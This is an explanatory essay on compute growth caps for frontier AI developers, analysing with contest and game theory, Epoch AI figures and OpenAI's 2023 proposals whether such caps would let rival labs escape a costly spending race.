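# Compute growth caps as a way for rival AI developers to escape a costly spending race

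## What a compute growth cap is and where the idea came from

A compute growth cap is a binding limit on the yearly growth in computing power that an AI developer may use to train its most capable models. It would apply to frontier developers (also called labs), the few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, that train the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Most supporters of such limits want them because they think fast progress in AI is dangerous. A cap could also benefit the labs financially. Each lab spends heavily on computing power partly because its rivals do, so if all of them spent less, perhaps none would fall behind and all would save money.

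### Training compute and who pays for it

The word "compute" can mean either hardware or the quantity of calculation it performs, as *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out. Training compute is a quantity of calculation, which *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defines as the total number of operations a computer needs to perform to train a model. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single step of arithmetic such as one multiplication. Labs also use their hardware for work other than training. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Gan (2026) distinguishes three uses: serving customers (inference), research that makes models more capable, and research that makes them safer. All three use the same chips, and much of the difficulty with caps arises because a lab can move chips from one use to another.

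Labs buy more compute each year because larger training runs have so far produced better models. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), says that the company saw consistent returns to scale across several research projects around 2017 and then sought much more compute than it had planned on, believing this was "the only way for us to be at the frontier". His account includes two reasons to buy more compute. It makes models better, which would be useful even to a lab with no competitors, and it helps a lab keep up with its rivals, a benefit that exists only because of the competition.

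Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, estimates in its running *Trends in AI* figures that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about ten-thousandfold in all. Labs ran more chips at once, trained for longer and used better chips. Better chips account for the smaller part of the growth: since 2023 a dollar has bought about 49 per cent more chip performance each year, while the cost of training has grown 3.5 times a year. Multiplying the two rates gives a little over five, which matches the growth in compute.

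The lab that trains a model often did not build the data centre it uses. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI mostly rent their compute, while Google and Meta mostly own theirs. The renters use cloud companies, such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which build data centres and hire out the computing power. Renters commit money through long contracts, and owners spend it on chips, buildings and power supply; "capital outlay" here covers both. OpenAI's rented data centres drew 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later.

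The roles of AI lab and compute supplier also overlap. Google rents chips to Anthropic and competes with it. In 2026 xAI, another lab, agreed to rent Anthropic all of one data centre and part of another for up to $15 billion a year. A cap on training would therefore affect companies differently. A lab that only rents compute might save money, while its supplier would lose some of the growth in sales to its best customer. A cap on the labs also would not cover all AI computing power. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most compute probably had access to less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025.

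### What a cap would limit, and what other limits would

A growth cap needs a rate, a starting level and a rule for counting. *The 0.2 OOMs/year target*, a 2023 forum post, supplies all three. It proposes that the compute used in the world's largest training run should grow by no more than 0.2 orders of magnitude (OOMs, or factors of ten) a year, which is 58 per cent a year, or a doubling every eighteen months. The cap would be 10²⁴ operations in 2022 and 10²⁵ in 2027, and would rise a hundredfold each decade. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 after a training run of an estimated 2.8 × 10²⁵ operations, a size the cap would not have allowed until March 2029.

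Under the post's definition, the count for a model built from an earlier model includes the operations used to train the earlier one, so a lab cannot avoid the limit by training in stages. If someone finds a method that halves the operations needed for a given result, operations count double for every model that uses it. This adjustment brings the limit closer to a limit on capability. *Training Compute Thresholds* instead recommends counting only the large initial training run, because regulators would otherwise have to measure again after each round of fine-tuning.

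The post's readers argued about where the cap should start. One objected that if it started below GPT-4, every lab without such a model would have to accept second-class standing until 2029, which would make adoption far less likely. The author replied that if the cap starts at the industry's level on the day of the agreement, anyone who wants a looser limit has a reason to delay. Both points seem right. A cap could instead limit each lab's growth to a percentage of its own total from the year before. The leader would lose nothing under that version, but the labs would stay in the same order, so a lab in third place would have little reason to welcome it.

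Under a cap as tight as 58 per cent, the largest training run could use 58 per cent more operations each year. If a dollar also buys 49 per cent more operations each year, the cost of that run would rise by about 6 per cent a year, whereas at present it more than triples. But labs pay to buy or rent chips, and a lab barred from training a bigger model can still buy the hardware and use it to serve customers. A growth cap on training therefore lowers a lab's spending only if the lab buys or rents fewer chips as a result.

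Three other kinds of limit are easy to confuse with a growth cap. One is a fixed ceiling, which doesn't rise over time. *Keep the Future Human* gives the example of a limit of 10²⁷ operations for training a model and 10²⁰ operations per second for running one. The draft treaty in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* would ban the development of systems above a set threshold. Once labs reach a fixed ceiling, the largest training run stops growing, whereas under a growth cap it keeps growing, but more slowly.

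A limit on capability restricts what models can do, however much compute went into them. OpenAI has recently proposed limits of this kind. In *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), its leaders wrote about limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Pachocki had already suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. But perplexity is hard to compare across labs. Davidmanheim (2026) noted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models split each word into more pieces than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity per piece, so a naive comparison would make Anthropic look closer to any given limit. Measuring compute by counting operations has its own problems, but the count means roughly the same thing in every lab.

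A government could instead limit the research share, the fraction of a lab's compute that goes to making models more capable. *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, suggests that the US government might require labs to put, say, 70 per cent of their compute into serving outside customers and 25 per cent into safety research that they publish, leaving 5 per cent for capability research. Labs would still earn money from their chips, which is much of the attraction. In Gan's model, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A common rule on research shares stretches this to 69 months, even though installed compute doubles every six months in both cases. The figures come from an illustrative scenario with assumed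 inputs, but under different inputs such a rule could still slow progress substantially without reducing chip purchases.

Only a limit on compute purchases directly reduces what developers spend on compute. AI Futures Project accordingly lists the supply of compute and its allocation as separate targets for regulation. Any other limit saves money only indirectly, if at all, by making the next purchase less worthwhile.

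### The dilemma in outline

The financial argument is based on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do, but all do better if everyone cooperates than if no one does.

Suppose two labs have equally good models and split a market equally. Each must decide whether to order a much larger data centre. Ordering one will win customers if the rival doesn't order, and is the only way to avoid losing them if the rival does, so each lab orders whatever it expects the other to do. When the data centres open, the models are again equally good and the market splits as before, but both labs now have a much larger data centre to pay for. Both would have been richer if neither had ordered. An enforced cap would have achieved this by preventing either lab from ordering the larger data centre. A mutual promise would not have been enough, because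 each lab would have gained by breaking it.

The story depends on the assumption that larger data centres only move customers from one lab to the other. If better models also bring in new customers who pay more than the data centres cost, both labs gain from ordering them, there is no dilemma, and a cap would only make the labs poorer.

### OpenAI's two proposals of 2023

The idea of limiting compute growth goes back to OpenAI, one of the companies that a cap would bind. In February 2023 it published *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which described its approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI systems generally smarter than humans. OpenAI wrote that at some point the leading developers might need to agree to limit "the rate of growth of compute" used to create new models. It did not specify a rate, a date or a means of enforcement. In the same paragraph, it called for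 independent audits, public standards on when to stop a training run, and government insight into the largest runs.

OpenAI's reasons were safety and time to adapt. It said that a gradual transition would let people and institutions see what was happening and adjust, and that a slower takeoff, meaning a slower climb from the first AGI to much more powerful successors, would be easier to make safe. The statement never raised the cost of racing as a concern. It mentioned the cap on OpenAI's shareholders' returns, but as a guard against the temptation to deploy something catastrophically dangerous. It also cited a clause in OpenAI's charter about helping other organisations with safety instead of racing them in the late stages of AGI development.

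The statement also gave a reason for not slowing down too early. The forum post *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond* quotes OpenAI as favouring an AGI that comes soon and then develops slowly, partly because there would be "less of a compute overhang". An overhang is a stock of computing power that somebody could suddenly use for a far larger training run. A cap on training tends to create one, because the gap between what labs may train and what they could train widens every year unless they also slow their chip purchases. A reader of *The 0.2 OOMs/year target* made the same objection and wanted the limit to rise slightly faster than hardware improves. Limiting chip purchases would ease the problem, and it is also the version of the cap that saves money.

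An open letter of March 2023, reproduced in Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023), quoted OpenAI's sentence about compute growth and replied, "We agree. That point is now." Its signatories wanted an immediate pause, which goes well beyond a limit on growth. The blogger Scott Alexander was warier of OpenAI's statement. In his reply on Astral Codex Ten, *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, he asks readers to imagine an oil company that promises to do everything environmentalists want, but only later, once climate change starts to be a real threat.

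In May 2023 OpenAI returned to the subject, this time proposing a limit on capability instead of compute. *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, suggested that the leading efforts could agree to limit the growth of frontier AI capability to a certain rate per year. A new international body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would back the agreement, and its inspectors would track compute. The change matters for the argument about spending, because a lab under a capability limit may still buy as many chips as it likes. The proposal's stated reasons were safety and the smooth integration of these systems with society. It mentioned cost only once, giving the falling cost of building superintelligence as one reason why stopping it would be so hard.

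This silence about money is only weak evidence that money wasn't a motive. A company asking for the public's trust gains little by adding that the measure would also help its finances. The sums were also small then. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. A financial motive that was hardly worth mentioning in 2023 could be strong now, even though those calling for slower development in 2026, including Pachocki, still mainly cite the dangers of AI.

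The 2023 statements show that a leading developer could contemplate a limit on growth, but they leave open whether frontier developers would gain financially from a binding cap on the growth of training compute. A separate question is whether developers act as if they believe they would gain. The answers could differ, because a cap might save labs money that they would still rather spend on a chance of winning, and a lab might ask for a cap out of fear while expecting to lose money from it.

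## When the spending race is a prisoner's dilemma

Suppose three labs compete for a market worth 900 a year, before subtracting what they spend on computing power to develop their models. Each lab spends either 100 or 200, and the labs split the market in proportion to their spending. If both rivals spend 100, a lab that also spends 100 gets 300 and keeps 200 after paying for its computing power. If it spends 200 instead, it gets 450 and keeps 250. The table gives its profit in every case.

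| What the two rivals spend | Profit from spending 100 | Profit from spending 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 and 100 | 200 | 250 |
| 100 and 200 | 125 | 160 |
| 200 and 200 | 80 | 100 |

Spending 200 earns a lab more in every row, so all three labs spend 200 and each keeps 100. If they had all spent 100, each would have had the same third of the market and kept 200. The extra 300 goes to chipmakers, cloud companies and power suppliers.

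These payoffs make a prisoner's dilemma. To show that AI firms are in one, it isn't enough to argue that a firm would lose by holding back alone, as people usually do, because a race that no firm can leave could still make them all richer.

### When labs can spend any amount

The economist Gordon Tullock introduced a general version of this game to study rent-seeking, in which people spend money to win a privilege, such as a monopoly, instead of producing something. N contenders compete for a prize V, and each gets a share of it (or a chance of winning it all) equal to its share of total spending. A lab that spends x while its rivals together spend R earns

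xV/(x + R) − x.

One more unit of spending raises a lab's income by VR/(x + R)², so the lab gains by spending more until this increase falls to 1, the cost of a unit. If all N labs are alike, R is (N − 1)x and total spending is Nx, so the condition becomes (N − 1)V/(N²x) = 1. Each lab therefore spends (N − 1)V/N². Its share of the prize is V/N, which leaves V/N² after spending. Corchón derives the same result in *The theory of contests* as a special case of a broader model. With three labs and a prize of 900, each spends 200 and keeps 100, so the outcome is the same as in the table even when labs can choose any amount.

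Total spending is (N − 1)V/N, so two labs together spend half the value of the prize, three labs two thirds, five labs four fifths and ten labs nine tenths. Each lab spends less as the number of labs grows, but the newcomers' spending more than makes up for it. A lab with a tenth of the market has little reason to care that its spending makes everyone's spending less effective, because nine tenths of that loss falls on others.

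The formula assumes that labs choose their spending at the same time, without seeing one another's plans, but real companies often announce data centres long before they open. *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) shows that when contenders move in turn and see what earlier ones have spent, even a few of them together spend almost as much as the prize is worth. The order makes no difference with only two contenders, but the formula may understate the loss for three to five labs.

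The common claim that each lab has a dominant strategy, meaning one that is best whatever its rivals do, is also weaker when labs can spend any amount. In the table, 200 is dominant, but in the full contest no amount is. If the two rivals spend 100 each, a lab does best by spending about 224. If they spend 300 each, it does best at about 135, and if they spend 450 each, it does best by spending nothing.

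A fixed prize also can't explain spending that rises every year. Suppose each lab spent 100 last year, so that the choice in the table is between spending the same again and doubling. The first doubling is profitable, but a second is not. If all three labs are at 200 and one of them doubles to 400, it gets 450 and keeps only 50 after its spending. Yet Epoch AI estimates that the cost of frontier training has grown by a factor of 3.5 a year. Either the labs expect the prize to grow, or they are still catching up after a time when they could not get the money or chips they wanted.

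The same logic holds when rivals choose growth rates instead of amounts. Noguer i Alonso (2026), in *Financial Epiplexity*, studies traders who use computing power to find patterns in market data, each of them choosing how fast to expand it. A trader gains by growing faster than the average. But growth is costly, and as everyone's computing power grows, the patterns that traders have already found lose their value sooner. In equilibrium all N traders grow at the same rate γ*, which satisfies

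R′(0)(1 − 1/N) − δ′(γ*)S/N = c′(γ*).

The first term is the gain from pulling slightly ahead of the others. The second is the trader's own share of the damage that faster growth does to existing patterns, where S is each trader's stock of those patterns. The right-hand side is the cost of the extra growth. All the traders pay this cost, but none of them pulls ahead. Noguer i Alonso calls this a Red Queen equilibrium, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place. Someone who controlled all the traders' budgets would set this purely competitive growth to zero, unless it also uncovered something new of general value.

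The result concerns financial traders and follows from payoffs that Noguer i Alonso assumes, so it isn't evidence about AI labs' finances. But it shows that rivals can face a prisoner's dilemma over growth rates as well as amounts, and a growth cap is a remedy for the growth-rate version.

### Who has applied the dilemma to AI spending

Investors and financial journalists have applied the idea mainly to competition between cloud companies, and less to labs. Edward Chancellor, a columnist for Reuters Breakingviews, wrote in an article reprinted by The Sun that cloud firms face "a classic prisoner's dilemma", because a firm that doesn't invest may lose business to rivals that do. He compared them with the European mobile phone companies that overpaid for 3G spectrum during the telecoms boom. The comparison assumes that cloud firms would be better off if they all spent less. That was true of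 the bidders for spectrum, because higher bids didn't create more of it, but a new data centre adds capacity that customers may pay to use. Chancellor drew on the views of Marathon Asset Management, an investment manager with an interest in how the market values these companies.

Sequoia Capital's *The Game Theory of AI CapEx* starts with a thought experiment in which someone controls the only AI company in the world and knows that AI will matter as much as the internet. That person would still build slowly, waiting for some revenue and seeing how the liquid cooling performed before changing the next design. Microsoft, Amazon and Google cannot wait, because each responds to the others and because scarce land, power and labour go to whoever orders first.

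The three-lab example leaves out the cost of spending too early. Rivals might spend a sensible total but buy chips that are out of date before the demand arrives. A growth cap could help with that even if the labs eventually spent just as much. Sequoia, a venture capital firm, has its own interest here because it invests in startups, and the essay describes the building boom as in effect a subsidy for them.

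The strongest claim comes from *Why the AI capex cycle is built to persist*, by Eiswert, a portfolio manager at the fund manager T. Rowe Price. He calls aggressive investment the dominant strategy whatever competitors do, and describes the outcome as a Nash equilibrium, in which no player gains by changing course alone. A prisoner's dilemma also requires that the companies would be richer if they all held back, and he does not argue that. He argues instead that demand soon absorbs new computing capacity with little fall in price. If he is right, the race may be profitable for the cloud companies. The article is partly marketing material, and its forecast that the spending can continue for another two or three years is favorable to holders of AI shares.

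Not every large technology company acts as if spending more were its dominant strategy. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) finds that Meta, Google, Amazon and Microsoft sharply raised their AI-related investment from 2023, while Apple made no comparable increase. Apple sells devices and does not rent out computing power, so it may be competing for a different prize.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* uses "prisoner's dilemma" for a different problem, in which labs and countries would gain safety by slowing down together. That dilemma could exist even if every data centre were highly profitable, so evidence for it does not show that the labs would save money by slowing down.

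### Whether spending enlarges the market

The fixed prize matters more than any other assumption in the example. Suppose instead that the prize is 900 plus b for every unit the labs jointly spend. Corchón's model allows the prize to grow with combined effort in this way. Because the labs split the prize in proportion to their spending, each gets back b for every unit it spends, on top of its share of the original 900, so a unit of spending effectively costs it 1 − b.

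If all three labs cut their spending from 200 to 100, each still gets a third of the 900, saves 100 and loses 100b in income, so joint restraint raises profit only if b is below 1. With b at 0.5, each lab earns 250 when all spend 100 and 200 when all spend 200, so the gain from restraint is half what it is with b at 0. With b at 1, each earns 300 either way. With b at 1.2, each earns 320 when all spend 100 and 340 when all spend 200, so a cap at 100 would cost each lab 20. Spending 200 is still each lab's better choice whatever its rivals do, but the labs are now better off than they would be under joint restraint. Game theorists call this game Deadlock.

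A market that grows with spending does not necessarily make the labs richer. If they can spend any amount, they respond to a higher b by spending more. Each lab spends (N − 1)V/N² divided by 1 − b, where V is the original prize. At b = 0.5, each of the three labs spends 400 instead of 200. The prize rises to 1,500 and each lab gets 500, but each still keeps 100 because its extra spending equals its gain from the larger market.

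In practice b probably falls as spending rises, because the labs take up the most profitable uses of computing power first. Their joint profit is then highest when one more unit of spending adds exactly one unit to the prize. Racing labs spend more than that. When one of N equal labs considers another unit, it gives a weight of only 1/N to what the unit adds to the prize. It gives the remaining weight, (N − 1)/N, to the average prize per unit of total spending, because the extra unit also wins it part of the prize from its rivals. While b is falling, this average is higher than b. If the average is 1.2, three labs stop only when b has dropped to 0.6.

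So a contest like this always involves some overspending, unless the labs cannot spend as much as they want. Eiswert puts the wait for new power infrastructure at three to five years. Shortages like that might already hold all the labs below the point where b equals 1, in which case a cap would make them poorer.

*Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) similarly examines whether cloud companies' investment brings in additional cash or only preserves their competitive position. Nobody has yet measured b for frontier labs. The nearest evidence comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to models from many companies and can switch between them by changing one line of code.

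There is plenty of evidence of growth. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) tracked weekly sales on OpenRouter from 2024 to 2026 and found that the marketplace's revenue grows about twelvefold during a typical frontier model's first year on sale. Total revenue grew more slowly at OpenAI and Anthropic, roughly threefold a year at the former and fourfold at the latter. People also find heavier uses for better models. Between March and October 2026, the average request from a coding agent, a program that writes software on its own, grew from 41,000 to 118,000 tokens, the pieces of text that models process. *Demand for LLMs* (2025), which also uses OpenRouter data, found that some new models mainly attract new users while others mainly take users from competitors.

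Customers in the same marketplace switch models quickly. Zhang and colleagues found that a frontier model loses half its share of revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period and 96 per cent within a year. Newer models from rival developers take about four fifths of the lost share. The developer's own newer models take between a tenth and a third, depending on how closely they substitute for the old one. However, these are the buyers who can switch most easily. Large companies with negotiated contracts do not appear in the data and probably switch more slowly.

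Price cuts seem to add little revenue. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) estimate that a 10 per cent price cut raises usage by only slightly more than 10 per cent in the short run. That counts against Eiswert's view that new demand will pay for new supply. But the estimate covers only the effect of lower prices, and a better model might open up uses that no price cut would.

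A market can grow while its customers switch suppliers, and neither trend is enough to work out b. The market might have grown nearly as fast with half the spending, because businesses take time to learn what existing models can do. That growth would be part of the original prize of 900, not b. Growth that does result from the labs' spending may also go to others. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that the closed models of the four leading US labs had only 23 per cent of OpenRouter's traffic by July 2026, even though their absolute usage was still rising. Some of the new demand that frontier models create probably goes to cheaper open-weight models, which anyone may download and run, and that part adds nothing to the labs' b.

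Zhang and colleagues come closest to estimating the gain from joint restraint. In a model fitted to their data, two equal developers decide each month whether to release a new version. If a release costs 0.6 per cent of the market's annual revenue, each competing developer releases four times a year, while a cartel maximising their joint profit would have each release three times. At a cost of 4 per cent, the figures are 1.5 and 1.3. The competing developers therefore overspend, but by much less than the factor of two in the three-lab example. The model holds the pace of research fixed whatever the developers do, so it covers the cost of turning research into products but omits the race in research itself, which may account for most of the avoidable spending.

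In the model, a cap could enrich the labs but leave their customers worse off. Counting the benefit to customers as well as the developers' profits, the best number of releases is twelve a year at the lower cost and four at the higher, both more than competition produces. The calculation leaves out any danger from faster progress.

### Other games that look similar

Heavy spending by every lab does not prove that the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma, or even in an ordinary contest. Sequoia Capital suggests another motive, which it calls defence. Only companies that can survive large write-offs can now afford to compete, so a rich company might rationally overbuild to keep others out.

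Suppose one of the three labs has far larger cash reserves. It spends 600 while the others stay at 200, takes in 540 and loses 60. Each of the others takes in 180 and loses 20. If the losses force them out, the survivor has the whole market of 900 and could make a profit of 800 a year by spending 100. Under a cap that held all three labs to 100, its profit would be 200 a year. A lab planning to outlast its rivals would therefore oppose the cap, even if they wanted it. The plan fails if the weaker labs find new investors, or if newcomers arrive once the market is profitable again.

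A strong lab may prefer the race even if no lab drops out. Corchón compares a contest between two contenders who value the prize differently with a ban that gives each an even chance of winning. A contender prefers the contest if it values the prize more than about 2.4 times as much as its rival does. The same holds for a lab whose rival must spend more than about 2.4 times as much to get the same effect. A cap that kept existing market shares would suit such a lab better than one that equalised them.

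Many people describe AI as a winner-take-all race. If one lab wins the entire 900, and each lab's chance equals its share of spending, average profits are the same as in the table, so labs that care only about the average face the same dilemma. Profits fall as a small lead in spending becomes more decisive. Contest theorists model this by making each contender's chance proportional to its spending raised to the power τ. *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) gives the resulting profit as V(1/N − (N − 1)τ/N²), or zero where the formula would turn negative. When τ is 1, this reduces to the familiar V/N². Three labs competing for 900 each keep 100 when τ is 1, 50 when it is 1.25, and nothing once it reaches 1.5. With two labs, profit falls to zero when τ reaches 2.

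The more decisive a lead is, the more the labs as a group would gain from restraint. But the lab that thinks it is ahead may not want restraint, since equal restraint takes away some of its advantage.

Current AI sales do not look like a winner-take-all market. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a developer that moves modestly ahead of two equal rivals raises its market share from 27 to 46 per cent, while one that falls behind by the same amount drops to 14 per cent. But a developer that jumps ahead loses more than half its lead within a year. Anthropic had the largest weekly revenue on OpenRouter in 106 of 116 weeks, yet its share moved between one third and two thirds, and at least two rivals kept a significant part of the market. Demirer and colleagues also found that no model dominates all uses. Current sales do not rule out a later prize that only one lab can win, such as AI that improves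 itself faster than rivals can follow. A lab that expects such a prize may spend far more than its current market justifies.

Changing one payoff in the example produces a game in which each lab would hold back if it were sure the others would. Suppose a lab that spends 200 while both rivals spend 100 earns 190 instead of 250, perhaps because some of its new capacity sits idle or because its conduct brings stricter regulation. Each lab then does best to spend 100 if both rivals do, but still does best to spend 200 if at least one rival does. The game is stable when all three labs spend 100 and when all three spend 200. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or stag hunt.

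The difference matters for policy because a lab in an assurance game has no reason to break a promise of restraint if it trusts the others to keep theirs. Credible information about rivals' spending might therefore be enough to sustain restraint without penalties.

Repeating the game can have a similar effect. In the original table, a lab that breaks a shared restraint gains 50 in the first year. If its rivals respond by racing permanently, it then loses 100 in every later year. Holding back is better for any lab that values next year's money at least a third as much as this year's. If the rivals take two years to notice, that threshold rises to 58 per cent. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) also finds, in a model of dangerous AI development, that firms are more tempted to stop cooperating when rivals take longer to see their progress.

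### Telling the games apart

A single lab's accounts are little help in estimating b. In the example, a lab that alone raises its spending from 100 to 200 earns 150 more, all of it from its two rivals, who lose 75 each. Executives who say that underinvesting is the greater risk for their own company could therefore be right whether b is 0 or 2. One would have to compare the labs' combined revenue with their combined spending.

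The most useful evidence would be an event that cut every lab's training at once for reasons unrelated to demand. If their combined revenue then fell by less than they had saved, b would be below 1. A general chip shortage is not a clean test, because it also reduces the labs' capacity to serve customers, and because some of the revenue from training arrives only years later.

Other observations would suggest that the race is a different game. A rich lab trying to exhaust its rivals would accept losses that make sense only if rivals leave the market, and would cut its spending once they had left. In a winner-take-all market, the leader would keep its customers even after rivals had matched its models. Labs in Deadlock would oppose a cap that bound them all equally and did not change their market shares, whereas equally placed labs in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game would support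 it.

Models fitted to the labs' present behaviour are weaker evidence. Gan concludes that impatience and a shared danger cannot by themselves explain how fast labs develop AI, and that the contest for the prize explains the rest. But Gan set the strength of that contest so that the model's labs would devote half their compute to research. The calculation therefore shows that a contest could explain the rest, but it is not independent evidence that the contest exists.

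A prisoner's dilemma and an assurance game are the hardest pair to distinguish. Axios reports that the employees who called for slower development in 2026 said that no lab could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". We would expect that in either game. Even if one lab slowed down and its rivals carried on, that would not show which game the labs are in, because in the three-lab assurance game a lab wants to hold back only if both others do.

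Experiments show that people often respond to what a rival has just done. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants in a race of at least five rounds. In each round, a player chose Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately but added to their risk of a setback. Raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 per cent had no detectable effect on how often players chose Unsafe. They were considerably more likely to choose it if their opponent had done so in the previous round, and falling behind also tended to push them towards it.

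The experiment had many rounds, and in a repeated prisoner's dilemma it can be sensible to answer restraint with restraint, even though a player with a dominant strategy in a single-round game would ignore the opponent's last move. The pattern therefore fits both games. It also comes from an analysis the researchers had not planned, and the participants were individuals choosing how much risk to take, not companies choosing how much to spend. To learn which game the labs are in, one would have to see what a lab does when it can verify that all its main rivals have stopped escalating, and no frontier lab has yet been in that position.

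## What an enforced growth cap would change, and where spending could move

An enforced growth cap would assure each lab that its rivals had slowed down too. It would limit a lab's training compute in year t, written C(t), to a set multiple g of what the lab used the year before:

C(t) ≤ g × C(t − 1).

Suppose two labs use 100 and 50 units of training compute this year. With a cap of g = 2, each lab's compute can at most double each year. Without a cap, assume it keeps growing fivefold a year. In both cases, assume a dollar buys 1.49 times as much compute each year. The fivefold and 1.49 rates are Epoch AI estimates. The table shows both labs' positions after three years, where one unit of money is the cost of one unit of compute today.

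| | Today | Year three, no cap | Year three, cap at doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger lab's compute | 100 | 12,500 | 800 |
| Smaller lab's compute | 50 | 6,250 | 400 |
| Larger lab's yearly bill | 100 | 3,780 | 242 |
| Smaller lab's yearly bill | 50 | 1,890 | 121 |

Each lab's yearly bill is about 38 times today's without the cap and 2.4 times today's with it. If compute grows by a factor of g each year, the bill grows by a factor of (g/1.49)ⁿ over n years, so capping g at 1.49 would keep the bill constant.

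The larger lab still has twice as much compute as the smaller one, so if market share depends on relative spending, the cap leaves both labs' shares unchanged.

The saving depends on how fast the labs would have grown without the cap, and fivefold growth may not last. If their compute only quadrupled each year, their bills without the cap would be 19 times today's after three years. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing partly by taking a larger share of the world's AI chips, which can't continue for long. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows only 2.5-fold a year. If the labs slowed to that rate, their bills after three years would be 4.7 times today's without the cap and 2.4 times with it. The cap would still cut their bills by about half, but that is a much smaller saving than in the table.

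The rule also encourages labs to train more than they otherwise would. A lab that trains less this year has a lower limit next year, so each lab has a reason to use its full allowance even when the training run isn't worth the cost. Before the rule takes effect, each lab has a reason to train an enormous model, because that raises its starting level. A regulator could avoid the first problem by letting each lab's allowance grow on a fixed schedule, whatever the lab used. To avoid the second, it would also have to base the starting level on a year that was already over.

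If a cap froze each lab's share of compute, a lab that is catching up would lose the most. Anthropic's cloud bill in 2025 was reportedly just over 40 per cent of OpenAI's. By the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, Anthropic was spending nearly $40 billion a year on compute and infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that OpenAI had committed to about $50 billion for the whole of 2026. A cap that covered all this compute and started from 2025 would have held Anthropic near 40 per cent of OpenAI's level. Now that the two are closer, Anthropic would give up less by accepting a cap.

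### One ceiling for every lab

A regulator could instead set the same ceiling for everyone and raise it each year, as the 2023 forum proposal for growth of 0.2 orders of magnitude a year would do. An equal ceiling can have a perverse effect when rivals are unequal. *Caps on Political Lobbying* (Che and Gale, 1998) models two lobbyists competing for a political prize as an all-pay auction, in which the one who spends more wins and neither gets any money back. Che and Gale suggest that the model also suits research and development contests.

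Suppose the prize is worth 100 to a strong lab, perhaps because it has more customers to sell to, and 50 to a weak one. The weak lab will never spend more than 50, so the strong lab could spend just over 50, win for certain and come out almost 50 ahead. It can usually win for less, because the weak lab has little reason to compete with a rival that can always outspend it.

In equilibrium, both labs choose their spending at random, because if either were predictable, the other would spend slightly more or give up. The strong lab is equally likely to spend any amount between 0 and 50, averaging 25. The weak lab spends nothing half the time and otherwise picks from the same range, averaging 12.5. Total spending averages 37.5, and the strong lab wins three-quarters of the time.

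Now suppose that neither lab may spend more than 24. If both spend 24, they tie, and each has an even chance of winning. Winning is worth 50 to the weak lab, so an even chance is worth 25, and the lab gains 1 on average by spending 24. The strong lab can no longer deter the weak lab by outspending it. Both labs therefore always spend 24, and total spending rises to 48.

The formulas in the article give these results for other caps:

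| Cap on each lab | Average total spending | Strong lab's average profit | Weak lab's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or 30 | 37.5 | 50 | 0 |
| 24 | 48 | 26 | 1 |
| 15 | 30 | 35 | 10 |
| 10 | 20 | 40 | 15 |

Caps between 18.75 and 25 raise the labs' total spending, and lower caps reduce it. But their joint profit rises only if the cap is below 12.5. With a cap of 15, the labs together spend 7.5 less than with no cap, yet their joint profit is 5 lower because the prize goes more often to the lab that would gain less from it.

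The strong lab loses under every cap in the table that changes anything, because it gives up an advantage worth more than the money it saves. It could gain from a cap if the two labs valued the prize more equally. For example, if the prize were worth 80 to the weak lab instead of 50, a cap of 24 would raise the strong lab's profit from 20 to 26.

A cap can also draw in more competitors. Without one, only the two labs that value the prize most spend anything. Suppose a third lab values the prize at 45. If all three labs spend up to a cap of 14, each has a one-in-three chance of winning. That chance is worth 15 to the third lab, more than the 14 it spends, so it enters. Total spending is then 42, instead of the 28 that two labs would spend. Che and Gale add that limiting each firm's research spending could shorten the time to an innovation, which is the opposite of what most supporters of a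 cap on AI want.

This result depends on the highest spender taking the whole prize. Current AI sales look more like a market that labs share in proportion to their spending. In that case, the two labs spend 33.3 in total without a cap and about 31.6 with a cap of 20, because the weak lab spends slightly more but the strong lab cuts its spending by a larger amount.

The cap in the model is also impossible to exceed. Kaplan and Wettstein (2005), in a comment on the article, examined caps that a player can exceed at an extra cost, such as a penalty or a less efficient way of spending. Such caps don't produce the perverse rise in spending, so that rise is less of a worry if AI developers can get around their cap, though a cap like that may not save much either. *The Effectiveness of Caps on Political Lobbying* adds that a lower cap may raise spending in a particular contest, but always lowers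 expected spending when it isn't yet known how much each rival values the prize.

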